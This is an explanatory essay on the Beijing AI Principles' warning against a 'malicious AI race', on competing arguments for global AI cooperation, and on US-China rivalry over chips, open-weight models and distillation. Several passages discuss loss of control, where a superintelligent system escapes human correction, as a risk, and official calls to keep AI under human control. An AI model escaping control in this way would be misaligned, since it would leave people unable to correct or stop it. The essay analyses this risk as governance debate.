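# International cooperation to avoid an AI race: the Beijing AI Principles and the case for a global governance ecosystem

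## What do the Beijing AI Principles say about a "malicious AI race"?

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen non-binding principles for the development, use and governance of artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute then six months old, released them on 25 May 2019 with the endorsement of leading Chinese universities and research institutes. The twelfth principle, "Harmony and Cooperation", contains an early call from China for international cooperation to avoid an AI race, in which states or companies speed up AI development for fear that a rival will get ahead.

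The principle is a single long sentence. In the English text, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance publishes as *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, it opens by calling for cooperation to build an "AI governance ecosystem". The text does not define the term, but the natural reading is many public and private bodies that govern AI together without a single head. The adjectives suggest a wide membership. The ecosystem should be "interdisciplinary" and "cross-domain", so it includes lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. It should also be "cross-sectoral" and "cross-organizational", which takes in companies, universities and government departments, and "cross-regional" and "global". Cooperation "should be actively developed", but the text does not specify who should develop it.

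The ecosystem should help the world "avoid malicious AI race". It should also let its members share their experience of governing AI, so that one country can learn from rules another has already tried. Finally, it should help them cope together with the effects of AI, following a philosophy the drafters call "Optimizing Symbiosis". The phrase comes from the lead drafter, Yi Zeng, and is hard to understand without some of Zeng's other work.

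### Zeng's idea of symbiosis

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list from the same research center, attributes a set of "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" to Zeng and dates it to a year before the Beijing text. Zeng's slides in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* treat "optimizing symbiosis" as another name for harmony and trace it to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE. In this tradition, harmony begins with the self, the family and the government and extends to relations among peoples and countries, to which Zeng adds relations between humans and AI.

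The same idea therefore covers two different problems: relations between countries, and relations between humans and machines. Between countries, Zeng's method is to look for views that all sides hold, widen that common ground, and reduce or at least manage the remaining differences. Rivals can do this while remaining rivals, and one of the slides has the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" Between humans and machines, the idea is more radical and has become more so over time. The center's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) predict that humans will probably no longer be at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". In a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough, and that human values must also adapt, which will be harder because human minds change slowly. The title of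 a 2025 paper by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, refers to this two-way adjustment.

Very little of Zeng's later philosophy is in the 2019 document. Its second principle, "For Humanity", requires AI research to serve people and "conform to human values", and does not suggest that those values should change. A government could therefore accept the call to avoid a race without accepting the later philosophy, and the endorsers in 2019 probably took "symbiosis" to mean little more than getting along.

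### Release and endorsers

Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Most resemble principles in other lists of AI ethics, such as doing good, controlling risks, reducing bias, obtaining informed consent and preparing workers for change. Zeng counted at least 76 such lists worldwide by the end of October 2020.

Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported on 26 May that the group had unveiled the Principles the day before. Many accounts give the date as 28 May, which is probably the date of the academy's web page.

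Accounts also differ on who signed. TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers. The center's record of the release instead lists Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance, AITISA. Xinhua's report is consistent with the center's record and describes the three companies as members of an industrial league. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold the companies to the principles, because an alliance's signature commits its members less clearly than their own signatures would.

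### Whether "malicious" is the right word

The phrase "malicious AI race" is odd English because "malicious" implies an intent to do harm. A race can cause harm even when every participant means well, because each cuts corners to avoid falling behind.

The phrase could be a translation of either of two Chinese expressions. *Èyì jìngzhēng* (恶意竞争) is competition with ill intent, and "malicious" is the literal translation of *èyì*. *Èxìng jìngzhēng* (恶性竞争) is the ordinary expression for a price war or other cut-throat rivalry that harms the participants whatever they intend, and "vicious" or "destructive" would be a closer translation of *èxìng*. The English wording suggests the first, since a translator working from *èxìng* would most likely have written "vicious". "Malicious AI race" also appears in both English versions of the Principles in circulation, although they differ elsewhere (one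 has a "community of common destiny" where the other has a "human community with a shared future"). The blogger greentfrapp, in *Beijing's AI Principles*, worked from the Chinese original soon after its release and found no significant difference from the English except "some mistranslations", but did not list them.

"Malicious" is probably a fair translation of the word, but it conveys the meaning poorly. The remedy in the same sentence is cooperation and shared experience, which can help rivals who distrust each other but does little against someone who wants to cause damage. "Destructive competition" fits that remedy better. A statement that Zeng and other scientists signed in October 2023, after a meeting on AI safety at Ditchley Park in England, uses different words for the two ideas. In the Chinese text on the website of Tsinghua AIR, a research institute at Tsinghua University, "malicious"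 describes actors who might cause the worst outcomes, while the word for the competition is *lǔmǎng*, "reckless".

"Race" may also be too strong. Both candidate expressions contain *jìngzhēng*, the general word for competition. Chinese speakers normally use *jìngsài* for an arms race.

### What the drafters left out

The Principles do not define "malicious AI race", and a better translation would not supply a definition. A defence ministry might call a race malicious because a rival is building AI to dominate others. A safety researcher would more likely mean that developers skip tests to release first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a guideline review published two months before the Beijing text, addresses this second kind of harm. It argues that an AI race, even one that exists only as a story people tell, makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely.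 A small company or a poor country might object instead that a few winners keep the data and platforms to themselves. The Principles oppose such monopolies separately, under "Open and Share".

These complaints call for different remedies, and the drafters did not choose among them. Deterrence or arms control might restrain an aggressive rival, and common safety standards might reduce carelessness among developers. Open platforms would help those whom the leaders exclude, but they could also make carelessness worse by bringing more competitors into the race.

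They do not seem to have objected to competition as such. In mid-2021 BAAI presented WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), ten times as many as GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI. BAAI's chairman described it as an attempt to build the biggest and most powerful model possible. Because the document does not define "malicious AI race", it is hard to tell whether BAAI saw nothing malicious in that attempt or the principle had no influence on the decision.

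The Principles do not name any country or company as the rival. They also contain no mechanism, such as a forum, a timetable or a duty to report, and no sanction for a signatory that races anyway. One of the governance principles, "Subdivision and Implementation", defers the detail to more specific guidelines. Two years later, Zeng (2021) still wrote that long-term international cooperation on AI needed a mechanism, and offered brain research, where scientists share data across borders, as a model.

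This is normal for a statement of principles, which creates no legal duties. No court can apply it and no inspector checks compliance, so a signatory that ignores it risks only its reputation. The Chinese state did not sign this one, and TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's highest administrative authority, neither wrote nor endorsed it. The government is linked to the text more loosely through BAAI, which has the backing of the science ministry and Beijing's city government, according to *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice. TechNode guessed that the ministry had very likely approved the text for publication.

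Such a statement can put a position on record, so that others can quote it back to the people who signed it. It can also give experts in different countries common terms and supply wording for later rules. TechNode saw particular value in the English version, because Chinese companies had until then mostly discussed AI ethics in Chinese, for a domestic audience. It also judged the text more substantial than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued three days earlier.

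Most commentators at the time doubted that the Principles would be enforced. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of approaches around the world, highlighted the clause on the race but noted that China's principles, like guidelines elsewhere, were not legally binding. *From What to How* found the Beijing text remarkably similar to European and OECD lists, but found a large gap between all such lists and practice, partly because people interpret the same principle differently. TechNode objected more sharply that the drafters ask developers to respect privacy, dignity and freedom while the Chinese state runs mass camera surveillance and Chinese researchers had published models that identify a person's ethnicity. It also named Alibaba and Baidu among the builders of "smart cities", in which surveillance cameras are a key part. TechNode published this less than three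 weeks after the release, too early for the Principles to have changed anything, but its examples show how much conduct would have to change before an endorsement meant much. A promise not to race would be harder to keep than a promise about cameras, because how much a developer gives up by keeping it depends on what rivals do.

### The government's eight principles

Some writers confuse the Beijing AI Principles with a government text published the following month. You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for instance, gives the right institute and date but lists eight principles that all come from the government text. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the science ministry established in March 2019, wrote those eight "Governance Principles" and published them on 17 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) presents the two as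 separate texts. It also lists Zeng as a member of the committee, which may help explain the confusion.

The June text is closer to the state, and it contains no warning about a malicious race. Its only mentions of competition encourage it, provided it is "open and orderly" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). It is therefore a mistake to cite the race clause as the Chinese government's position.

The Chinese titles are easier to tell apart. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) gives the BAAI text's title as 《人工智能北京共识》, literally the "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". UNESCO's *人工智能与教育北京共识* (2019), which came out of a conference on AI in education the same month, is also called a Beijing Consensus.

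### Terms for what the race is about

The last of the fifteen principles, "Long-term Planning", encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. This was unusual for a list of principles in 2019, but by 2026 the subject had become central to the argument about an AI race.

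Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers need compute to build and run these systems, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Because compute is physical and expensive, governments can count it or withhold it from rivals more easily than they can ideas.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as a sign of China's rapid progress at the frontier. Publishing the parameters helps everyone else reach the same capability sooner, and the developer cannot take them back afterwards. An agreement among a few leading companies would not cover the copies already in circulation.

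Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) ranks it as potentially the worst of three dangers for the United States in a race with China, alongside losing the race and provoking a conflict that might turn nuclear. Neither country wins if a superintelligent system escapes control. The term has since entered official Chinese speech. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping at the 2026 World AI Forum on the need for measures "to forestall loss of control". The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 also asked for "controllability", but as one item in a list with maturity, robustness and reliability, which are ordinary qualities of well-made software.

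## How do governments and researchers justify calls for cooperation?

Governments and researchers give four main reasons for cooperating on AI: a race between developers endangers everyone, poorer countries have as much right to the technology as rich ones, democracies should write its rules together, and people must stay in control of AI. A single speech often combines several of these reasons, although they lead to different choices of partners and policies. For example, cooperation among democracies leaves China out, and equal access means spreading powerful AI more widely, which may alarm people who are mainly worried about the danger.

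### Shared danger

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) called for cooperation two years before BAAI released its own principles. Researchers agreed on them at a conference at Asilomar, in California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The fifth of the 23 principles, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

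This principle is more precise than the Beijing clause because it specifies the harm, carelessness about safety, and calls on the teams themselves to prevent it. It does not rule out competition that doesn't compromise safety. The phrase "arms race" appears only in a separate principle about lethal autonomous weapons.

Conn (2017) collected reactions to the principle for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners selfish, because the racer accepts a higher chance of harm to everyone in return for a higher chance of private gain. Elon Musk said companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that races will crush one that does not. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that researchers must first develop a more cooperative culture. That might work if Greene is right, but if Musk is right, a company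 that held back alone would lose, and good intentions would not help without some assurance that its rivals would hold back too.

OpenAI offered an assurance of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was unusually concrete, but it left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safe enough to help. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment makes it hard for the company to convince its rivals that it is not racing.

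Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, left the promise out of a newer list in *Our principles*. He instead expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter because it includes governments and allows for a halt to OpenAI's own work, but it doesn't specify a trigger or require OpenAI to help a competitor. The largest developers have also weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute finding reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

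*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, so each would be protecting itself by cooperating. It also warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

### Equal access to the technology

The Chinese government has put more weight on fairness. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, said that every country has the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase is China's usual term for American sanctions and export controls, although the Initiative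 does not name the United States.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) turned this into thirteen points. Most concern spreading AI through data centres, shared data, open-source software, training courses and joint laboratories, and only the tenth is mainly about safety. The ministry wants governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, gain real access to AI.

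The moral argument for cooperation is serious whatever China's motives. If AI becomes as important as its developers expect, countries without it will fall further behind and have little say in its rules. Xi Jinping has called this outcome a "new historical injustice". Many governments seem to find the argument attractive. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Brazil and ten African states were among the 29 countries that signed the agreement to found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

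The Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) makes a related argument in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. Paraná accepts that the rivalry between the United States and China is real, but argues that talk of a race makes it worse. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. American restrictions then push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances persuade Washington to restrict more. This can happen even if neither government wants it. A state magazine has an obvious reason to print this view, but the argument does not depend on who prints it, and Paraná criticises Chinese acceleration as well as American.

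Equal access conflicts with the argument from shared danger. In the 2023 Initiative, the ministry wants developers to make AI available under open-source terms, but also wants to keep it from terrorists and organised criminals, who can download a capable open-weight model once it is public. The 2025 plan mentions safety guidelines for open-source communities but does not describe them.

### Shared values among democracies

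Western governments have more often justified cooperation by appealing to shared values. The United States at first refused to join the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for the responsible use of the technology, because it feared the forum's focus on ethics would slow innovation. It joined in May 2020. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, a comparison of European and American policy, concludes that it did so mainly to counter China and to see AI develop in line with "American values". Four months after joining, the United States set up a separate partnership with allies on AI in defence.

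There is a reasonable case for starting with allies, because countries that trust one another can share sensitive information, and those that already limit state surveillance can more easily agree on rules for it. But a group without China cannot remove the fear of being overtaken by China, and it may even help its members race. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* describes how the US government changed partners while hardly changing its view of the competition.

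Commitments have been weak even among allies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the G7, a group of rich democracies, made risk reports voluntary in its Hiroshima Process so that no member would hold back its industry. According to the paper, governments praise "responsible AI" together and then postpone or dilute anything that would constrain them.

### Human control and the change in China's wording

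At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi made the most prominent argument that cooperation is needed to keep AI under human control. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "is always under human control". He warned that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (*shīkòng*, 失控).

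The Chinese state had made some progress since its expert committee wrote the central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2019).

| Text | Control of AI | Form of cooperation | Barriers to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government principles, June 2019 | "Controllability" of systems; research on risks from more advanced AI | Dialogue towards "broad consensus" | Not mentioned |
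| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | A possible international institution within the UN framework | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Controllability"; emergency response to safety risks | The UN as "main channel" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Human control; measures to "forestall loss of control" | A "consensus-based global governance framework" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |

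The change was uneven, since the phrase "human control" appears in the 2023 text but not in the 2025 plan. Xi's 2026 warning also had a precedent. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should run both fast and steadily. His speech mostly added the authority of his rank, which matters because Chinese officials take their wording from the top. Two months after the speech, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and that its evolution might exceed human control.

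None of the four texts in the table mentions an AI race. The nearest official equivalent to the Beijing clause is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning against "reckless competition among countries" at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. Ding called the likely result a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

Other positions hardly changed across the four texts. All of them present development and safety as complementary, call for a governance framework based on consensus, and affirm each country's right to its own approach. The 2019 committee wanted "full respect for each country's principles and practices", and the Foreign Ministry repeated this almost word for word in 2023. This position makes it easy for many governments to join, but it would be an awkward basis for strict common limits or inspections. None of the texts proposes slowing the development of frontier AI.

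### The case for winning

In July 2025, three days before China published its Action Plan, President Donald Trump said at a summit in Washington that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". His predecessor, Joe Biden, had a similar aim but was more discreet about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of private conversations with Biden's senior staff, according to which they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead.

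In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a fuller argument. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and is now head of national security at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He began by arguing that whichever country leads in AI will shape the world order, and that it matters a great deal whether democracies or an authoritarian party set the standard.

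Chhabra argues that the Chinese Communist Party does not want coexistence. Its policy of "dual circulation" aims to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries dependent on Chinese products. If so, China will buy American chips only until it can make its own, and a concession now would bring no lasting benefit. Chhabra compares this with 5G networks, arguing that Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese firms were strong enough to push them out.

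Chhabra's argument turns to chips because they are the one input the United States can still withhold. China has plenty of electricity and engineers, but the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones in late 2025, by Chhabra's figures, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. As a reason to keep this gap open, Chhabra quotes Xi's admission to the party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative".

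Much of this argument is persuasive. A government that believes its rival will use AI to coerce others has a strong reason to stay ahead, and a large lead might also give it time to be careful. The weakest step is inferring from Xi's ambition that China wants total dominance, since almost any country that was behind would want to catch up. The argument also has little bearing on loss of control, because an American lead does not protect against it. A government can support chip controls and still want to talk to Beijing about accidents. These positions conflict only if China makes ending the controls a condition for talks.

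American companies have also argued for winning the AI race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often appealed to what it calls "AI nationalism", the idea that AI carries a nation's values and that hostility between countries is to be expected. Several of the companies that warn of Chinese dominance would gain from lighter regulation at home or from a weaker Chinese competitor. Anthropic stands to gain in this way from chip controls, although it has also given up business by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies worldwide.

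### What comparisons of AI principles have found

If cooperation is such a common demand, it should appear often in the many lists of AI principles. Several researchers have counted.

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 lists of AI principles, thirteen from academic and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from companies. The only Chinese list was Yi Zeng's own. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics and used a language model to add words of similar meaning. The terms for "collaboration" included "partnership", "cooperation" and "dialogue", and companies used them more than the other groups did. The researchers suspected that companies talk about collaboration because they have less of it than universities. Counting words has limits, since "race" refers to rivalry in the Asilomar text but to ethnicity in a trade union's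 list. The paper also found that most lists ignored artificial general intelligence, and it recommended long-term planning for it. The Beijing text included a principle titled "Long-term Planning" the following year.

The best-known review of AI ethics documents, by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019, covered 84 of them. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they identified eleven values, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common. Cooperation was not among the eleven, and solidarity, perhaps the closest to it, was the least common. American and British organisations had written two-fifths of the documents, so the apparent agreement was partly between organisations from two closely linked countries.

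A revised version of Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* records which topics appear in 21 AI ethics guidelines, including the Beijing AI Principles. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17, while a combined category for military uses, dual-use technology and the "AI arms race" appears in seven. Hagendorff observes that the most popular topics are those for which engineers already have technical fixes, and there is no such fix for a race between rivals.

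The figure of seven is probably too low. Hagendorff did not mark this category for either the Beijing AI Principles or the OpenAI Charter, perhaps because of its military emphasis, although both explicitly warn of a race. Hagendorff also reports that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats, yet the Asilomar list calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Such counts are good evidence that racing was a minority concern in 2019, but not of the minority's exact size.

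Two governments can also use the same word to mean different things, which counting cannot show. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the June 2019 Chinese principles with the requirements an expert group drew up for the European Union. Both lists include privacy, which in Europe means protection from companies and the state. In China, they argue, it means protection from companies and criminals, while the state keeps full access. On fairness, the European experts are concerned with discrimination against individuals and vulnerable groups, and the Chinese committee is also concerned with poor regions and backward industries. Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese views to Confucian trust in a virtuous government, and the European views to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian rule.

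The finding about privacy matters because a treaty that used the word without defining it would settle very little. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They argue that Europeans write strict duties and the Chinese write softer aspirations, and their example is that China wants to eliminate prejudice only "as much as possible". That phrase is in the English version that China Daily published of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is not in the other English translation, where the instruction to developers is simply to eliminate bias and discrimination. The softer wording may therefore come partly from the translator.

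Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* discusses a hopeful argument for cooperation made in 2020 by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. They see mistrust, especially between the United States and China, as one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, fed by political tension and a belief that Eastern and Western values cannot be reconciled. They think more of this mistrust comes from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement, than people suppose. Their best example is China's 2017 national AI plan. In their reading, the original aimed to make China "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Some translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry.

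ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues add that rivals can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, support many of the same human rights on different grounds. Some philosophers object that such rules have too little content to require anything. The reply is that a rule is stronger when several traditions support it independently. That reply seems right for narrow, concrete rules, such as a duty to report a dangerous accident, but it is less convincing for privacy, where people disagree about the rule itself.

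Better translation will not resolve everything, either. Chhabra's concern rests on what Xi told the Politburo about seizing the initiative, and a more careful English version would probably not remove it. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) complained that widely used ethics frameworks carry one culture's assumptions about harm and fairness into places that do not share them, and that inequality limits who takes part in writing the rules. More conversation between Washington and Beijing would do little to solve these problems.

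### Whether Beijing's appeals are sincere

Sceptics regard China's calls for cooperation as a bid for influence or for relief from export controls. There is good evidence for this in the texts. In a single paragraph of his Shanghai speech, Xi demanded human control and objected to "overstretching" national security. Fortune (2026) connected the objection with the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Vaid described the visit as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for thirty countries, which is the kind of help that wins support. Chinese scholars make the connection openly too. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* says that governance should not become an instrument of "technological containment".

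People on each side tend to quote only the half of Xi's remarks that they like. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. Its memo on promising signals from China quotes Xi's sentence on human control but leaves out the complaint about national security that immediately follows, so a reader would not learn that he made the two demands together.

The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Chinese institutions and the expert committee called for international cooperation in May and June 2019, more than three years before the United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Those early texts contain no complaint about coercive measures. The complaint appeared in 2023, which suggests that Beijing added it to a position it already held. A desire for influence could still have been a motive from the start.

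A call for cooperation can also be both self-interested and sincere. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI and resented the chip controls would say what Xi said. Self-interest may even make the fear more believable, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power at least as much as it threatened anyone else. Similarly, Chhabra's employer benefits from the controls, but Chhabra may still be right about them.

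More access to chips would benefit China whether or not its leaders worry about losing control of AI, so asking for it is weak evidence that they do. Limiting its own most advanced developers, or letting foreigners inspect its data centres, would be much better evidence, because China would be giving something up. It has offered neither in any of the four texts.

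## Are the United States and China in an AI race, and does it cost safety?

The United States and China compete in AI, but the word "race" covers at least four contests: for market share, military use, national prestige and superintelligence. Plenty of evidence shows that they compete for customers, but little suggests that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence before the Americans do. Competition seems to have weakened safety rules and company promises, although it is harder to show that any particular AI system is more dangerous as a result.

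The contests differ in what the loser stands to lose. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens a race for economic supremacy to securing oil, and one for military supremacy to building nuclear weapons. The loser of an economic race keeps its share of the customers, whereas on some accounts a country that comes second to superintelligence might be permanently at the winner's mercy. American politicians mostly want a general technological lead over China, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States can keep that lead without racing to superintelligence.

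### How far apart the competitors are

Outsiders cannot measure the gap between the two countries directly, because companies keep some of their models private. Researchers usually compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

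Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's measurements of general ability and cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 standard tests (benchmarks), some with secret questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
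|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

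Open-weight models do better on tests whose questions are public. Their developers may have trained them on those questions or similar ones, so the shorter estimates of their lag are probably too low. But a model can be months behind and only slightly worse. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

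All these figures describe released models, so they don't show what companies in either country are holding back. They also don't show whether Chinese developers are trying to overtake the Americans or only to follow them cheaply.

### Market share

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to give away the model's weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this lets other firms run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Low prices also help, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Chinese models have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies.

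Both governments encourage this contest. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as the world running on "the American technology stack". China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for the technology, aims to get AI into as many industries as possible. It does not mention artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

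American officials accuse Chinese companies of keeping up through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

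Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, the race is unusual, because the follower depends on the leader and could not easily overtake it. American companies that sped up would also speed up their Chinese competitors.

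China has begun to guard its own technology as well. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. China evidently thinks its technology is worth protecting, but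 the lenient treatment of open-source work is hard to square with a race in which each side hides its best technology.

### Military use

The American and Chinese militaries both want AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The two countries' spending is hard to compare because China does not publish what its military spends on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, so Wang had a commercial reason to make the gap sound large.

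The United States also gave military reasons for the export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Some of the officials behind the controls were also worried about artificial general intelligence, believing that whichever country built it first would gain irreversible dominance.

US policy has been less consistent since then. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip, to China, which annoyed national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. Anthropic has called for tighter controls.

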